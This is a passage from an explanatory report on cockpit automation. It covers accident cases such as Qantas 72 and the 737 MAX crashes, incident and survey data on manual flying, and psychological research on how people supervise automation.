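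After the crash, regulators still disagreed about the urgency. A week after it, Taiwan ordered China Airlines to make the change promptly, and the airline finished in September. France gave operators 24 months to make the change, while the FAA gave them 60 days.

The Commission's report criticizes the pilots extensively, including for the captain's late takeover and their poor coordination. But the Commission also doubted that better training would be enough. It argued that routine training can only partly prepare crews for functions they rarely use, especially under stress, and asked the French authorities to review the design with that in mind. Pilots naturally push harder when the nose will not go down, and on this aircraft doing so made the problem worse.

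### Qantas 72: bad data passes the filter

On 7 October 2008, Qantas 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 ft on its way from Singapore to Perth. An A330 has three air data inertial reference units, which supply its computers with measurements such as airspeed, attitude and angle of attack. One of them began sending intermittent false values, or spikes, and the autopilot disconnected. Two minutes later, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by commanding the aircraft to pitch down.

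To filter out bad data, the computers compared the three angle-of-attack readings and normally used the average of two. If one of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then went back to live data. For example, if the true angle was 2 degrees and a spike read 50, they kept using 2 degrees. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, they used it as valid data. An angle of attack that large would mean a stall, so the envelope protection lowered the nose.

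FlightGlobal reports that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. A message copied into the pilots' forum thread *Qantas emergency landing*, apparently from Airbus to its operators, describes the aircraft pitching from 2 degrees nose-up to 8 degrees nose-down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not seem to respond. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes after the first. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed safely.

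The pilots had little chance of working out the cause in time. According to the same forum message, the faulty unit was also producing false stall and overspeed warnings, along with several system warnings, and the captain's display had lost its attitude information. The computers on Air France 447 dropped their stall protection when the speed measurements disagreed, but on Qantas 72 the protection stayed active and acted on a false measurement.

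The design flaw was very hard to discover through service experience alone. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the ATSB's finding that this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The ATSB noted in an interim report that a unit had behaved similarly on two other flights without any upset, which fits the explanation that the timing of the spikes mattered as well as their size. The unit manufacturer's safety analysis had not identified data spikes as a possible failure, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*. Nobody has established what triggered the spikes, but Airbus redesigned the filter.

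### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302: trim that kept coming back

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was a flight-control function separate from the autopilot. It acted only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. Boeing added it so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). If the measured angle of attack was too large, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down.

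The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS used only one of them at a time. A high reading made MCAS trim nose down for up to about ten seconds. The pilot could interrupt MCAS and trim back with a thumb switch on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS trimmed nose down again. A sensor stuck at a false high value could keep this cycle going indefinitely.

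On earlier 737s, pulling the control column back stops the electric trim from running nose down. Boeing bypassed this safeguard for MCAS because MCAS was meant to work when the pilot might be pulling. As at Nagoya, the pilot's instinctive reaction did not stop the trim.

A pair of cutout switches between the pilots did stop it, but they cut all electric power to the stabiliser trim, so the thumb switches stopped working too. The pilots then had to turn a large wheel beside their seats, which moved the stabiliser through cables.

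Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty sensor that mechanics had recently installed. The aircraft had behaved similarly on its previous flight, but the crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete and nobody fixed the problem, according to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). On that flight the pilots, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and flew on to their destination. They did not know that MCAS existed, but they recognised that the trim was running when it should not have been.

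The captain of Flight 610 countered the nose-down trim more than 20 times with his thumb switch. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed back in shorter bursts, so each cycle left the nose further down. Neither used the cutout switches. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. In a presentation to the victims' families, KNKT blamed errors in the aircraft's design and a lack of information for crews, among other factors (The Jakarta Post, 2019). Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in the final report.

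Boeing then sent operators information on MCAS, and regulators ordered the operators to give pilots instructions for countering it. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines 302 therefore knew more about it when their left sensor failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The sensor's vane had broken off, most likely after hitting a bird, according to the NTSB. MCAS began pushing the nose down once the crew had retracted the flaps. The pilots stopped it by moving the switches to cutout.

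But the stabiliser was still tilted nose down, and air loads on the tail prevented the pilots from turning the wheel far enough to correct it. They were pulling back hard to keep the nose up, which deflected the elevator and added to the load on the stabiliser's screw mechanism. For given positions of the surfaces, that load increases with the square of the airspeed, so at 340 knots it is (340/250)², or about 1.85 times, what it would be at 250 knots. Thrust was still at its take-off setting, and the aircraft had exceeded its 340-knot limit.

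Pilots can reduce the load by easing off the column for a moment while they turn the trim wheel, but the nose drops as they do so, which makes this a poor option close to the ground. On Flight 302 the crew evidently switched the electric trim back on and trimmed up briefly. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

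Investigators disagreed over how much of this to blame on MCAS. The Ethiopian report named MCAS's activation as the only probable cause, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. In comments quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB replied that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have allowed a recovery. It pointed to the crew's handling of thrust and the airline's training, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The BEA (2023) agreed with the Ethiopian investigators about MCAS but wanted more analysis of what the crew did before it first activated.

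The NTSB was probably right that a crew that cut thrust early could have kept the wheel movable. But the false sensor reading was also setting off the stick shaker, and a pilot warned of a stall has a strong reason not to reduce thrust. The pilots had received written instructions but no formal training on this failure. They found the right switches and still could not fly the aircraft, so the existence of a procedure is weaker evidence that they could have recovered than the NTSB's wording suggests.

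### JetBlue 1230: a fault downstream of the autopilot

On 30 October 2025 JetBlue 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark, pitched down at 35,000 ft in clear, smooth air. It lost only about 100 ft, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB record reproduced by the search site NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

The autopilot stayed on throughout the upset and helped with the recovery. The BEA reports in its notice *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the autopilot corrected the pitch after four to five seconds. The upset probably occurred as one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) took over from another. These computers use commands from the sidestick or the autopilot to move the elevators and ailerons. JetBlue traced the fault to the second ELAC and replaced it, according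 to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. If the pilots had disconnected the autopilot, their commands would have passed through the same computers.

Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need a fix. Regulators required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight, which in effect returned them from the L104 software standard to an earlier one. Within days fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. According to the headline of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, the software that Airbus withdrew was meant to protect against loss of control.

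The solar explanation is in doubt because Space.com, quoted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*, described radiation levels that day as unremarkable. But an upset can happen without a solar storm, because a single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory or processor. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that aircraft normally have several channels make the same calculation and outvote one that is wrong, and that software can keep three copies of critical data. Daniels, a safety engineer, offers a guess that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check.

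The cause is still officially undetermined. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued by the European aviation regulator in July, replaced the emergency order but still described the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB has published a preliminary report but no probable cause. In EASA's worst case, the elevator moves violently enough to exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure, which neither a pilot nor an autopilot could correct afterward.

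### What a crew needs in order to take back control

To override automation that is working against them, pilots have to detect the problem, identify its cause, stop it and then physically recover the aircraft.

| Flight | Detect | Identify | Stop | Recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China Airlines 140 | Yes, the wheel was heavy | No, the crew did not realise where the stabiliser was | Yes, but late | No, the stabiliser was fully nose up |
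| Qantas 72 | Yes, at once | Not in time | No, each command ended without the crew stopping it | Yes |
| Lion Air 610 | Yes | No | Only for seconds at a time | No |
| Ethiopian 302 | Yes | Well enough to use the cutout switches | Yes, until electric trim came back on | No, the trim wheel was too heavy |
| JetBlue 1230 | Yes | A fault message named the computer | No action needed | Yes, through the autopilot |

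Unlike in the accidents where nobody was watching the speed or altitude, these crews usually noticed that something was wrong. They could feel a heavy control wheel or a sudden drop. Identifying the cause was harder, because the same symptom can have several causes that require different responses. Disconnecting the autopilot was the right response at Nagoya but would have had no effect on MCAS.

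Stopping the automation also left the stabiliser where the automation had moved it. At Nagoya the autopilots were off for the last part of the flight, and on Ethiopian 302 the cutout switches had stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser, but the pilots had too little height, or too much speed, to move it back. How easily pilots can override a system therefore depends partly on how far it can move the controls before they stop it.

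Engineers wrote the logic behind all five events. Investigators could trace most of it afterwards, and manufacturers could correct specific rules. Boeing, for example, changed MCAS so that both sensors must agree before it activates. But these corrections helped only later crews. The pilots of Lion Air 610 could not have looked up MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. Even if learned autopilots would be harder to override, these events show that rule-based ones are not always easy to override.

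In October 2026, an FAA panel ruled on a milder go-around fault in the 737 MAX. When a crew abandoned a landing, the aircraft's software could force the autopilot into a simpler pitch mode, which adds to the pilots' workload. The panel found that this was not a safety concern because "pilots retain full control of the aircraft" and the indications are clear, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing 737 Max Glitch Found Not to Be Safety Issue by FAA* (2026). The crew at Nagoya had neither full control nor clear indications.

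## What incident records, flight data and pilot surveys show

Accident reports leave out both flights on which the crew caught an automation problem in time and flights that automation kept safe, for example by holding the aircraft level while the crew dealt with a warning.

Accident reports alone can't show whether an error is linked with crashing, because calculating a crash rate also requires a count of flights with and without the error. Suppose pilots make a certain error in 60% of accidents. If they also make it on 60% of ordinary flights, the error has no visible link with crashing. If they make it on only 10% of ordinary flights, flights with the error crash 13.5 times as often as flights without it, because (0.6/0.1) ÷ (0.4/0.9) = 13.5.

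### The 2013 study of flight path management

An FAA rulemaking committee and a joint government and industry safety team asked a working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and academics to update the FAA's 1996 review of cockpit automation. The group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) draws on four main sets of records and on interviews with eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

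| Records | Number | How a case entered the sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accident reports | 26 | The accident followed the 1996 review, involved flight path management and had a final report by July 2009 |
| Major incident reports | 20 | The same, but the event fell short of an accident |
| Voluntary reports | 734, from 2001 to 2007 | A pilot or controller chose to file one, and a keyword search found it |
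| Observed airline flights | 9,155 | A trained observer rode along on a sample of normal flights |

An early press account, AVweb's *Automation Erodes Pilot Skills*, linked reliance on automation to about 60% of the accidents the group had reviewed. The final report's figure is instead for manual-handling errors, which were identified as a factor in more than 60% of the 26 accident reports (at least 16).

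That category includes wrong recoveries from stalls and other upsets, wrong flap settings, poor monitoring of speed and mismanagement of the autothrottle. It would probably include the errors of the Turkish 1951 crew, who let the speed drop with the autopilot and autothrottle both on. In some of the accidents, pilots failed to take over by hand because they had not noticed that the automation had disconnected. The group also found that manual-handling errors tended to occur alongside poor understanding of the automation, poor crew coordination and failures to cross-check. The 60% figure therefore does not distinguish pilots who had lost the skill of flying by hand from pilots who did not know that they needed to use it.

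The group concluded that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and hesitate to intervene, and that mode confusion was still occurring 17 years after the first review. It added that its counts do not show how often these problems occur in airline flying. Voluntary reports are a good source on what a pilot intended or misunderstood, which accident investigators often cannot reconstruct, but the number of reports depends on who chooses to file them.

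The observed flights come closest to supplying the missing comparison because nothing had to go wrong for a flight to enter the sample, although crews may fly more carefully with an observer behind them. The observers recorded, for example, what followed an unstabilised approach, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or not properly set up for landing at a point where it should be steady. Out of every 1,000 such approaches, about 870 ended in a normal landing and 100 in a safe landing with some limit exceeded, such as touching down slightly long. In the other 30, the crew went around, and in about 29 of those they exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. An accident file would contain almost none of these flights, so it could not be used to show that crews exceeded limits more often when they went around, which was the safer choice, than when they landed.

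The observers also found that only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally programmed it. Pilots routinely change what the automation is doing, nearly always without incident, and few databases record these changes. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group worried that safety work based only on errors could lead designers to remove something pilots do well. One of its examples is a Malaysian Boeing 777 that suffered an upset near Perth in 2005. A software flaw let the autopilot and other systems use readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. No checklist covered the situation, so the crew had to rely on their own knowledge of the aircraft.

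### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Manufacturers publish accident rates per flight. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations by their cockpit technology. The rates below are ten-year averages, ending in 2025 for the two newer generations and in the last years of heavy use for the two older ones.

| Generation | New technology | Ten years ending | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft destroyed or written off per million flights |
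| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, from 1952 | Early autopilots | Around 1981 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2, from 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | Around 2008 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers | 2025 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The large fall is hard to reconcile with any claim that automation has made airline flying more dangerous overall, but it is unclear how much of it is due to the autopilot. The first two rows come from different eras, with different engines, air traffic control and training, and Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. It attributes the drop in collisions with terrain between generations 2 and 3 partly to a terrain warning system, which alerts the pilots but does not fly the aircraft.

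Comparing generations 3 and 4 over the same decade is fairer, but both have autopilots, autothrottles and flight management computers. Generation 4 mainly added fly-by-wire and envelope protection. The comparison also reflects differences between airlines and routes, and the figures for written-off aircraft are biased against older jets, which are worth less and so become uneconomic to repair after less damage. The 737 MAX is a recent aircraft but counts as generation 3, so the generation 4 rate excludes the two MCAS crashes.

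The ratio is unstable because there are so few accidents. Generation 4 jets made about 21 million flights in 2025, so a rate of 0.04 per million flights means less than one fatal accident a year. If Airbus leaves out accidents that killed only people on the ground, the rates become 0.02 and 0.13, and the gap grows from three and a half times to more than six. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft. The Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people that June would have added one for generation 4, but Airbus excluded it because investigators had not yet established the cause.

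The evidence for envelope protection is stronger. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* reports a rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 91% lower in generation 4 than in generation 3, with none in generation 4 over the last decade. Airbus has a commercial interest in this result because it sells most of these aircraft, but an effect this large is unlikely to come entirely from differences between airlines. However, the definition of loss of control favours the technology, because an accident caused mainly by a system failure goes into another category. If Qantas 72 had crashed after its protection function acted on false data, it would probably not have counted as a loss of control.

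The total also varies by source. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives eight fatal accidents for the year. The Airbus figures give three, but they cover only jets with room for more than 40 passengers.

### Electronic cockpits and autopilots in light aircraft

Small piston aircraft allow a closer comparison because manufacturers in the early 2000s sold similar models with either electronic displays, known as glass cockpits, or conventional dials. The NTSB's safety study *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010) combined manufacturers' records, investigation files and a survey of flying activity. It covered more than 8,000 aircraft built between 2002 and 2006, according to a press release quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Study Shows That Introducing "Glass Cockpits" in General Aviation Doesn't Lead to Expected Safety Improvements*.

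The Board had expected the glass cockpits to be safer. Aircraft with them had fewer accidents in total, but their accidents were more often fatal. *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*, an instructor's blog post, gives the fatal accident rate as 1.03 per 100,000 flight hours with glass, 2.4 times the rate of 0.43 without. The post also gives the 2007 rate for all light aircraft, including some more than 80 years old, as 1.18, so the new aircraft with the most modern displays did little better than the fleet as a whole.

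The difference can't be blamed on the displays alone. AVweb reported that the accidents in glass-cockpit aircraft more often involved a pilot flying alone, and more often involved weather or terrain. The pilots tended to be older, with more hours and an instrument rating, which qualifies them to fly in cloud. These patterns suggest that people used the aircraft differently. A rate per flight hour counts an hour spent crossing mountains alone in bad weather the same as an hour of practice landings with an instructor, although the first is more dangerous whatever displays the aircraft has.

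The study also examined displays rather than autopilots, so it bears on overreliance only indirectly. The NTSB thought that complexity and variation between models were part of the problem. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2010) letter, it made six recommendations to the FAA about the move to electronic displays. These included training for specific equipment and better tracking of faults, according to AVweb's summary.

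A later study by the Air Safety Institute of AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, covered 20,000 aircraft delivered between 1996 and 2010. According to Flying's *Glass Cockpits Provide No Safety Benefit, Study Says*, the study found that glass cockpits had not lowered accident rates, and that aircraft with them had higher rates during take-offs, landings and go-arounds. Pilots of small aircraft normally fly take-offs and landings by hand, so trust in an autopilot cannot easily explain the higher rates. Lack of practice, unfamiliar displays or faster aircraft might.

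The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US body concerned with flying outside the airlines, warns about automation more directly in a briefing on controlled flight into terrain. In these accidents, a pilot who has not lost control flies into the ground, water or an obstacle. The committee estimates that about 40 happen in a typical year and roughly half are fatal, AVweb reports. It names automation as a contributing factor because an autopilot can hold heading and altitude while ice builds up, the fuel goes out of balance or a sensor sends false readings. The autopilot on China Airlines 006 hid the effect of a failed engine in the same way. Some light-aircraft autopilots also cannot relate the aircraft's position to the terrain, so they will hold a selected altitude even when a hillside is in the way.

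The committee describes a plausible mechanism but does not say how many of the accidents happened with an autopilot on, and other causes clearly account for many of them. In its review of 41 accidents, 11 pilots had flown into cloud or poor visibility while navigating by sight, and all 11 accidents were fatal. Six of those pilots held instrument ratings. Many other accidents are collisions with wires less than 200 ft above the ground, where a pilot is unlikely to be using an autopilot. The committee also credits newer cockpit technology with reducing the number of these accidents.

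### What pilots and airlines report about manual flying

Surveys can reach pilots who have never had an accident. The largest recent one, the *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, had 5,650 respondents. More than a third of them skipped the later questions, including those on reluctance to disconnect the autopilot.

Of the 3,452 pilots who answered, 37% said they had at some time been reluctant to disengage the autopilot. This figure does not measure overreliance, because many said they were tired, in bad weather or in crowded airspace, when leaving a working autopilot on can be good judgement. Others gave more worrying reasons, such as trusting the automation more than their own flying, or fearing that the company would punish them for straying outside its limits.

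In answer to another question, some 79% of pilots said they would prefer to keep the automation on after losing situation awareness, until they had recovered it. Situation awareness means a clear picture of where the aircraft is and what it is doing. Nearly all of these pilots gave workload as a reason, and only 6% cited a lack of confidence in their own flying. The question did not specify whether the autopilot had caused the confusion, and the right choice depends on that. Leaving the autopilot on gives a confused crew time to think if it is holding the aircraft steady, but prolongs the problem if its behavior is what confused them.

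Airline policy restricts manual flying for many of these pilots. Only 36% said their airline allowed and supported it without limitations. The figure was 57% among pilots based in Europe and 13% among those in the Middle East and North Africa. About a quarter of the respondents were based in the latter region and only 4% in North America, so a sample in proportion to the world's pilots could have given a quite different overall figure. Some pilots described rules against switching off the autothrottle at any time. When IATA asked pilots to rank the causes of declining manual skill, 1,129 put airline policy first and 762 put lack of practice first.

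Pilots have long reported this decline. In a 1998 Australian government survey cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, 43% said their manual flying had got worse after they moved to advanced aircraft. IATA says its own survey confirms that a significant number of pilots have lost skill and come to depend on automation, but the survey shows only that pilots think so. The group behind the 2013 study heard the same concern in almost every interview, but few interviewees could offer direct evidence, because airlines did not usually collect any.

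### How much pilots fly by hand

The IATA report states that airline pilots fly by hand only for the first and last few minutes of each flight. This is inferred from survey answers, not measured, but arithmetic shows that it can be true. Many respondents gave 400 or 500 ft as the lowest height at which they engage the autopilot after take-off, and most disconnect it at about 1,000 ft on approach. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 ft/min reaches 500 ft in 15 seconds. On a standard 3-degree glidepath at 140 knots, it descends at about 740 ft/min, so the last 1,000 ft take 81 seconds. Hand flying therefore totals about a minute and a half per flight. Nearly half of the respondents fly fewer than five flights in a typical working week. If two pilots take turns on four flights, each flies by hand for about three minutes a week.

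Many pilots said they do more than this minimum, hand flying until they first level off or pass 10,000 ft. One does so up to 15,000 ft on every departure. But 53% said they flew none of their approaches with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off. Pilots who hand fly with the flight director on are still following its command bars, so they get less practice in working out what pitch and thrust the aircraft needs. Only 168 of 3,778 pilots reported recent hand flying at cruising altitude, where the co-pilots of Air France 447 had to take over.

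Airlines could replace these estimates with measurements, because their flight-data programmes already record what aircraft and pilots do. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes an analysis of such data, which Sunjoo Advani of the consultancy IDT presented at a training conference. At a large airline outside Europe, 25 to 30% of pilots began using a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Airliners need little rudder in normal flight, so this suggests poor technique, although the landings that followed were not necessarily bad.

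Advani also described a senior instructor who struggled to fly straight and level with the automation off. The aircraft was in direct law, a fly-by-wire backup mode in which the computers no longer smooth or limit the pilot's commands. Pilots rarely encounter direct law in service, so the story is poor evidence about ordinary hand flying, though it is better evidence about what might happen after a serious failure.

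IDT's accompanying survey covered training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers). About 30% admitted that they had limited knowledge of how well their own airline's pilots could fly by hand. Respondents also said that pilots avoid practising because they are afraid of showing up in the flight data. Several pilots had told IATA the same thing five years earlier. An airline that punishes deviations will therefore collect reassuring data from pilots who leave the autopilot on, and learn little about how they would fly without it.

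A working paper published by ICAO (2019), the United Nations aviation agency, called on governments to identify and mitigate "automation dependency". It also proposed a panel on training and licensing to develop recommendations for maintaining manual flying skills. For regulators trying to identify dependency, what pilots do in the first seconds after disconnecting the autopilot is a better candidate for measurement than hours of autopilot use, since a pilot can use the autopilot all day and still fly well without it. However, the rudder figures from one airline cannot show a decline without the same measurements from earlier years or from pilots who practise more. Researchers have so far made such comparisons mostly in simulators.

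## Why people supervise automation badly: theory and simulator experiments

Psychologists worried about how well pilots supervise automation before most of the accidents described above happened. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a report for NASA, Wiener and Curry (1980) assumed that an autopilot nearly always does its job well and asked what happens to the person watching it.

Researchers have studied several of their questions ever since. Does someone watching a system detect its failures better or worse than someone operating it? Is there a "warmup" delay when a passive monitor has to take control? How quickly do manual skills fade, and does occasional practice preserve them? How does the equipment's reliability affect a pilot's ability to handle a failure?

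Wiener and Curry's evidence came mostly from incidents, including two in which pilots noticed a problem but were slow to act on it. In one, an autopilot followed a bend in the glidepath signal 500 ft above the ground and pitched down sharply. The pilot knew what was happening but did not react until the aircraft was dangerously low. In the other, the autopilot turned the wrong way over a checkpoint. The crew noticed immediately, yet the aircraft turned more than 45 degrees before the pilot acted.

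The evidence on lost flying skill came from airline training departments. One airline's training manager wrote that good first officers became inactive or complacent after only eight or nine months on the L-1011, the type that Eastern 401's crew flew. The airline doubled the time these pilots spent training on real routes before they became captains of older aircraft. But Wiener and Curry knew of no accident report that listed lost flying skill as a contributing factor.

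### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is still the most cited explanation. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. In her argument, a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which tends to be an arbitrary set of difficult tasks. They also have to watch the automation and take over if it fails.

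Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator brings a process to a new target value with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a beginner. Rusty operators also cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy control. And since they take over only when something is wrong, they need more skill than usual.

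Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to act at once cannot do this, as was the case for the captain of Air France 447 when he was called back from his rest break to a stalling aircraft.

Bainbridge also cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect the event instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

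Bainbridge's last argument is that even a perfectly attentive monitor has "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than a person, so the person cannot verify each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

That conclusion is too strong for a simple autopilot function such as altitude hold, because a pilot can check the altimeter to see whether it is working without repeating the calculation. It is more convincing for something like a fuel-saving descent path, which the flight management computer calculates from more variables than a pilot can handle mentally. It also applies when the automation masks a fault, as on China Airlines 006. Bainbridge had warned two years before that flight that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure.

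She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice at intervening. Training is limited, though, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. She also thought it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) have since argued in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that her own field's standard solutions (training, procedures, design and automation) can also make the original problem worse.

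Bainbridge's paper is an argument with few measurements, so it gives no idea of how large these effects are.

### Misuse, disuse and false alarms

Relying on automation too little can also be dangerous. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, use "misuse" for overreliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions, and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. They use "abuse" for designers and managers automating functions without due regard for how this will affect people's performance. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse.

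Disuse often starts with false alarms, which can be common even when a warning system is accurate. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs on one approach in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99% of these cases but also sounds on one safe approach in 1,000. In a million approaches, it gives 99 true warnings and about 1,000 false ones, so about 10 in 11 warnings are false. A designer can reduce the false warnings by making the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers.

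Wiener and Curry reported that the ground proximity warning system had greatly reduced collisions with terrain, although pilots complained about its false alarms. They also described a crew that continued an approach despite three of its warnings. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast and ran off the far end, seriously injuring one person. Telling pilots to trust automation less could therefore do harm if they come to distrust warning systems like this one.

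### When better reliability makes each failure more dangerous

Pilots who see fewer failures get less practice at catching them. The invented figures below show how this can affect total risk. The rate of uncaught failures is the failure rate multiplied by the share that crews miss.

| System | One failure every | Failures per million hours | Share that crews miss | Uncaught failures per million hours |
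| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10,000 hours | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| B | 1,000,000 hours | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| C | 50,000 hours | 20 | 30% | 6 |

If an airline replaces system A with system B, which fails a hundredth as often, and crews become ten times as likely to miss each failure, the number of uncaught failures still drops by 90%. An investigator who examined only the failures would see crews doing much worse with B, even though B is much safer.

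System C fails a fifth as often as System A but still produces more uncaught failures, because crews miss six times the share of its failures. Wiener and Curry suspected something like this. They suggested that crews would become good at handling very unreliable equipment and would seldom need to handle failures of very reliable equipment, but that equipment of intermediate reliability could be "quite insidious".

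Crews miss 5% of failures with A, so their miss rate can rise at most 20-fold, to 100%. A replacement that fails less than a twentieth as often as A must therefore reduce uncaught failures, however inattentive its crews become, but a smaller improvement might not.

The calculation treats every failure as equally harmful and ignores the mistakes pilots would make without the system. It also depends on knowing how the miss rate changes with reliability, which experimenters have tried to measure.

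### Experiments on missed failures

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested 24 adults on a simple computer flight simulation. Each participant used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to maintain the right levels. An automated routine handled a third task, watching four gauges for malfunctions.

Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the routine detected one, a red light came on and the routine corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press a key.

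For some participants, the routine caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions throughout, either 14 or nine. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the alternating routine soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those with the constant routine caught far fewer, and the gap widened over time. When the routine stopped working altogether in the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

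The researchers thought that unchanging automation led people to form an opinion of it early and then stop checking it. People did about equally well whether the unchanging automation caught 14 malfunctions or nine. This seems to contradict Wiener and Curry's suggestion that the level of reliability matters, but the 24 participants were divided into four groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

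Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people, probably including the original 24. The difference between constant and varying reliability again appeared after about 20 minutes. When the gauges were the only task, however, participants caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. They were therefore able to monitor the gauges, but stopped doing it well when they had other work to do.

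"Complacency" may be an unfair name for this. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, though they also warned them that the routine was imperfect and needed supervision. Giving most of one's attention to the tasks that aren't automated is fairly sensible. Being busy with other tasks also fits the accidents better than boredom does. The Eastern crew was dealing with a light bulb when the L-1011 began to descend, and the Turkish crew was working through a checklist as their plane lost speed.

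The miss rates from these experiments can't be used in the table above. Even the better version of the routine missed 12 malfunctions an hour, while system A fails once in 10,000 hours. An airline pilot who flies 600 hours a year would see that about once in 17 years. People probably watch less carefully for something that rare than for something that happens every five minutes. On the other hand, airliners have alarms for many failures, and a second pilot who may notice the rest.

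In the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues also tested for the delay that Wiener and Curry had asked about. Another 24 young adults did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one or none of them to the computer for the next ten, and then did all three by hand again. They performed about as well afterwards as before. But the researchers averaged performance over each ten-minute period, so they could have missed a short delay. A ten-second lapse would take up less than 2% of the period, and a nine-second delay was enough for the Turkish aircraft to stall.

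### Following a wrong cue

Automation bias means relying on automated cues, or on their absence, despite contrary evidence. Acting on a wrong cue is an error of commission, and missing a problem because no cue appeared is an error of omission.

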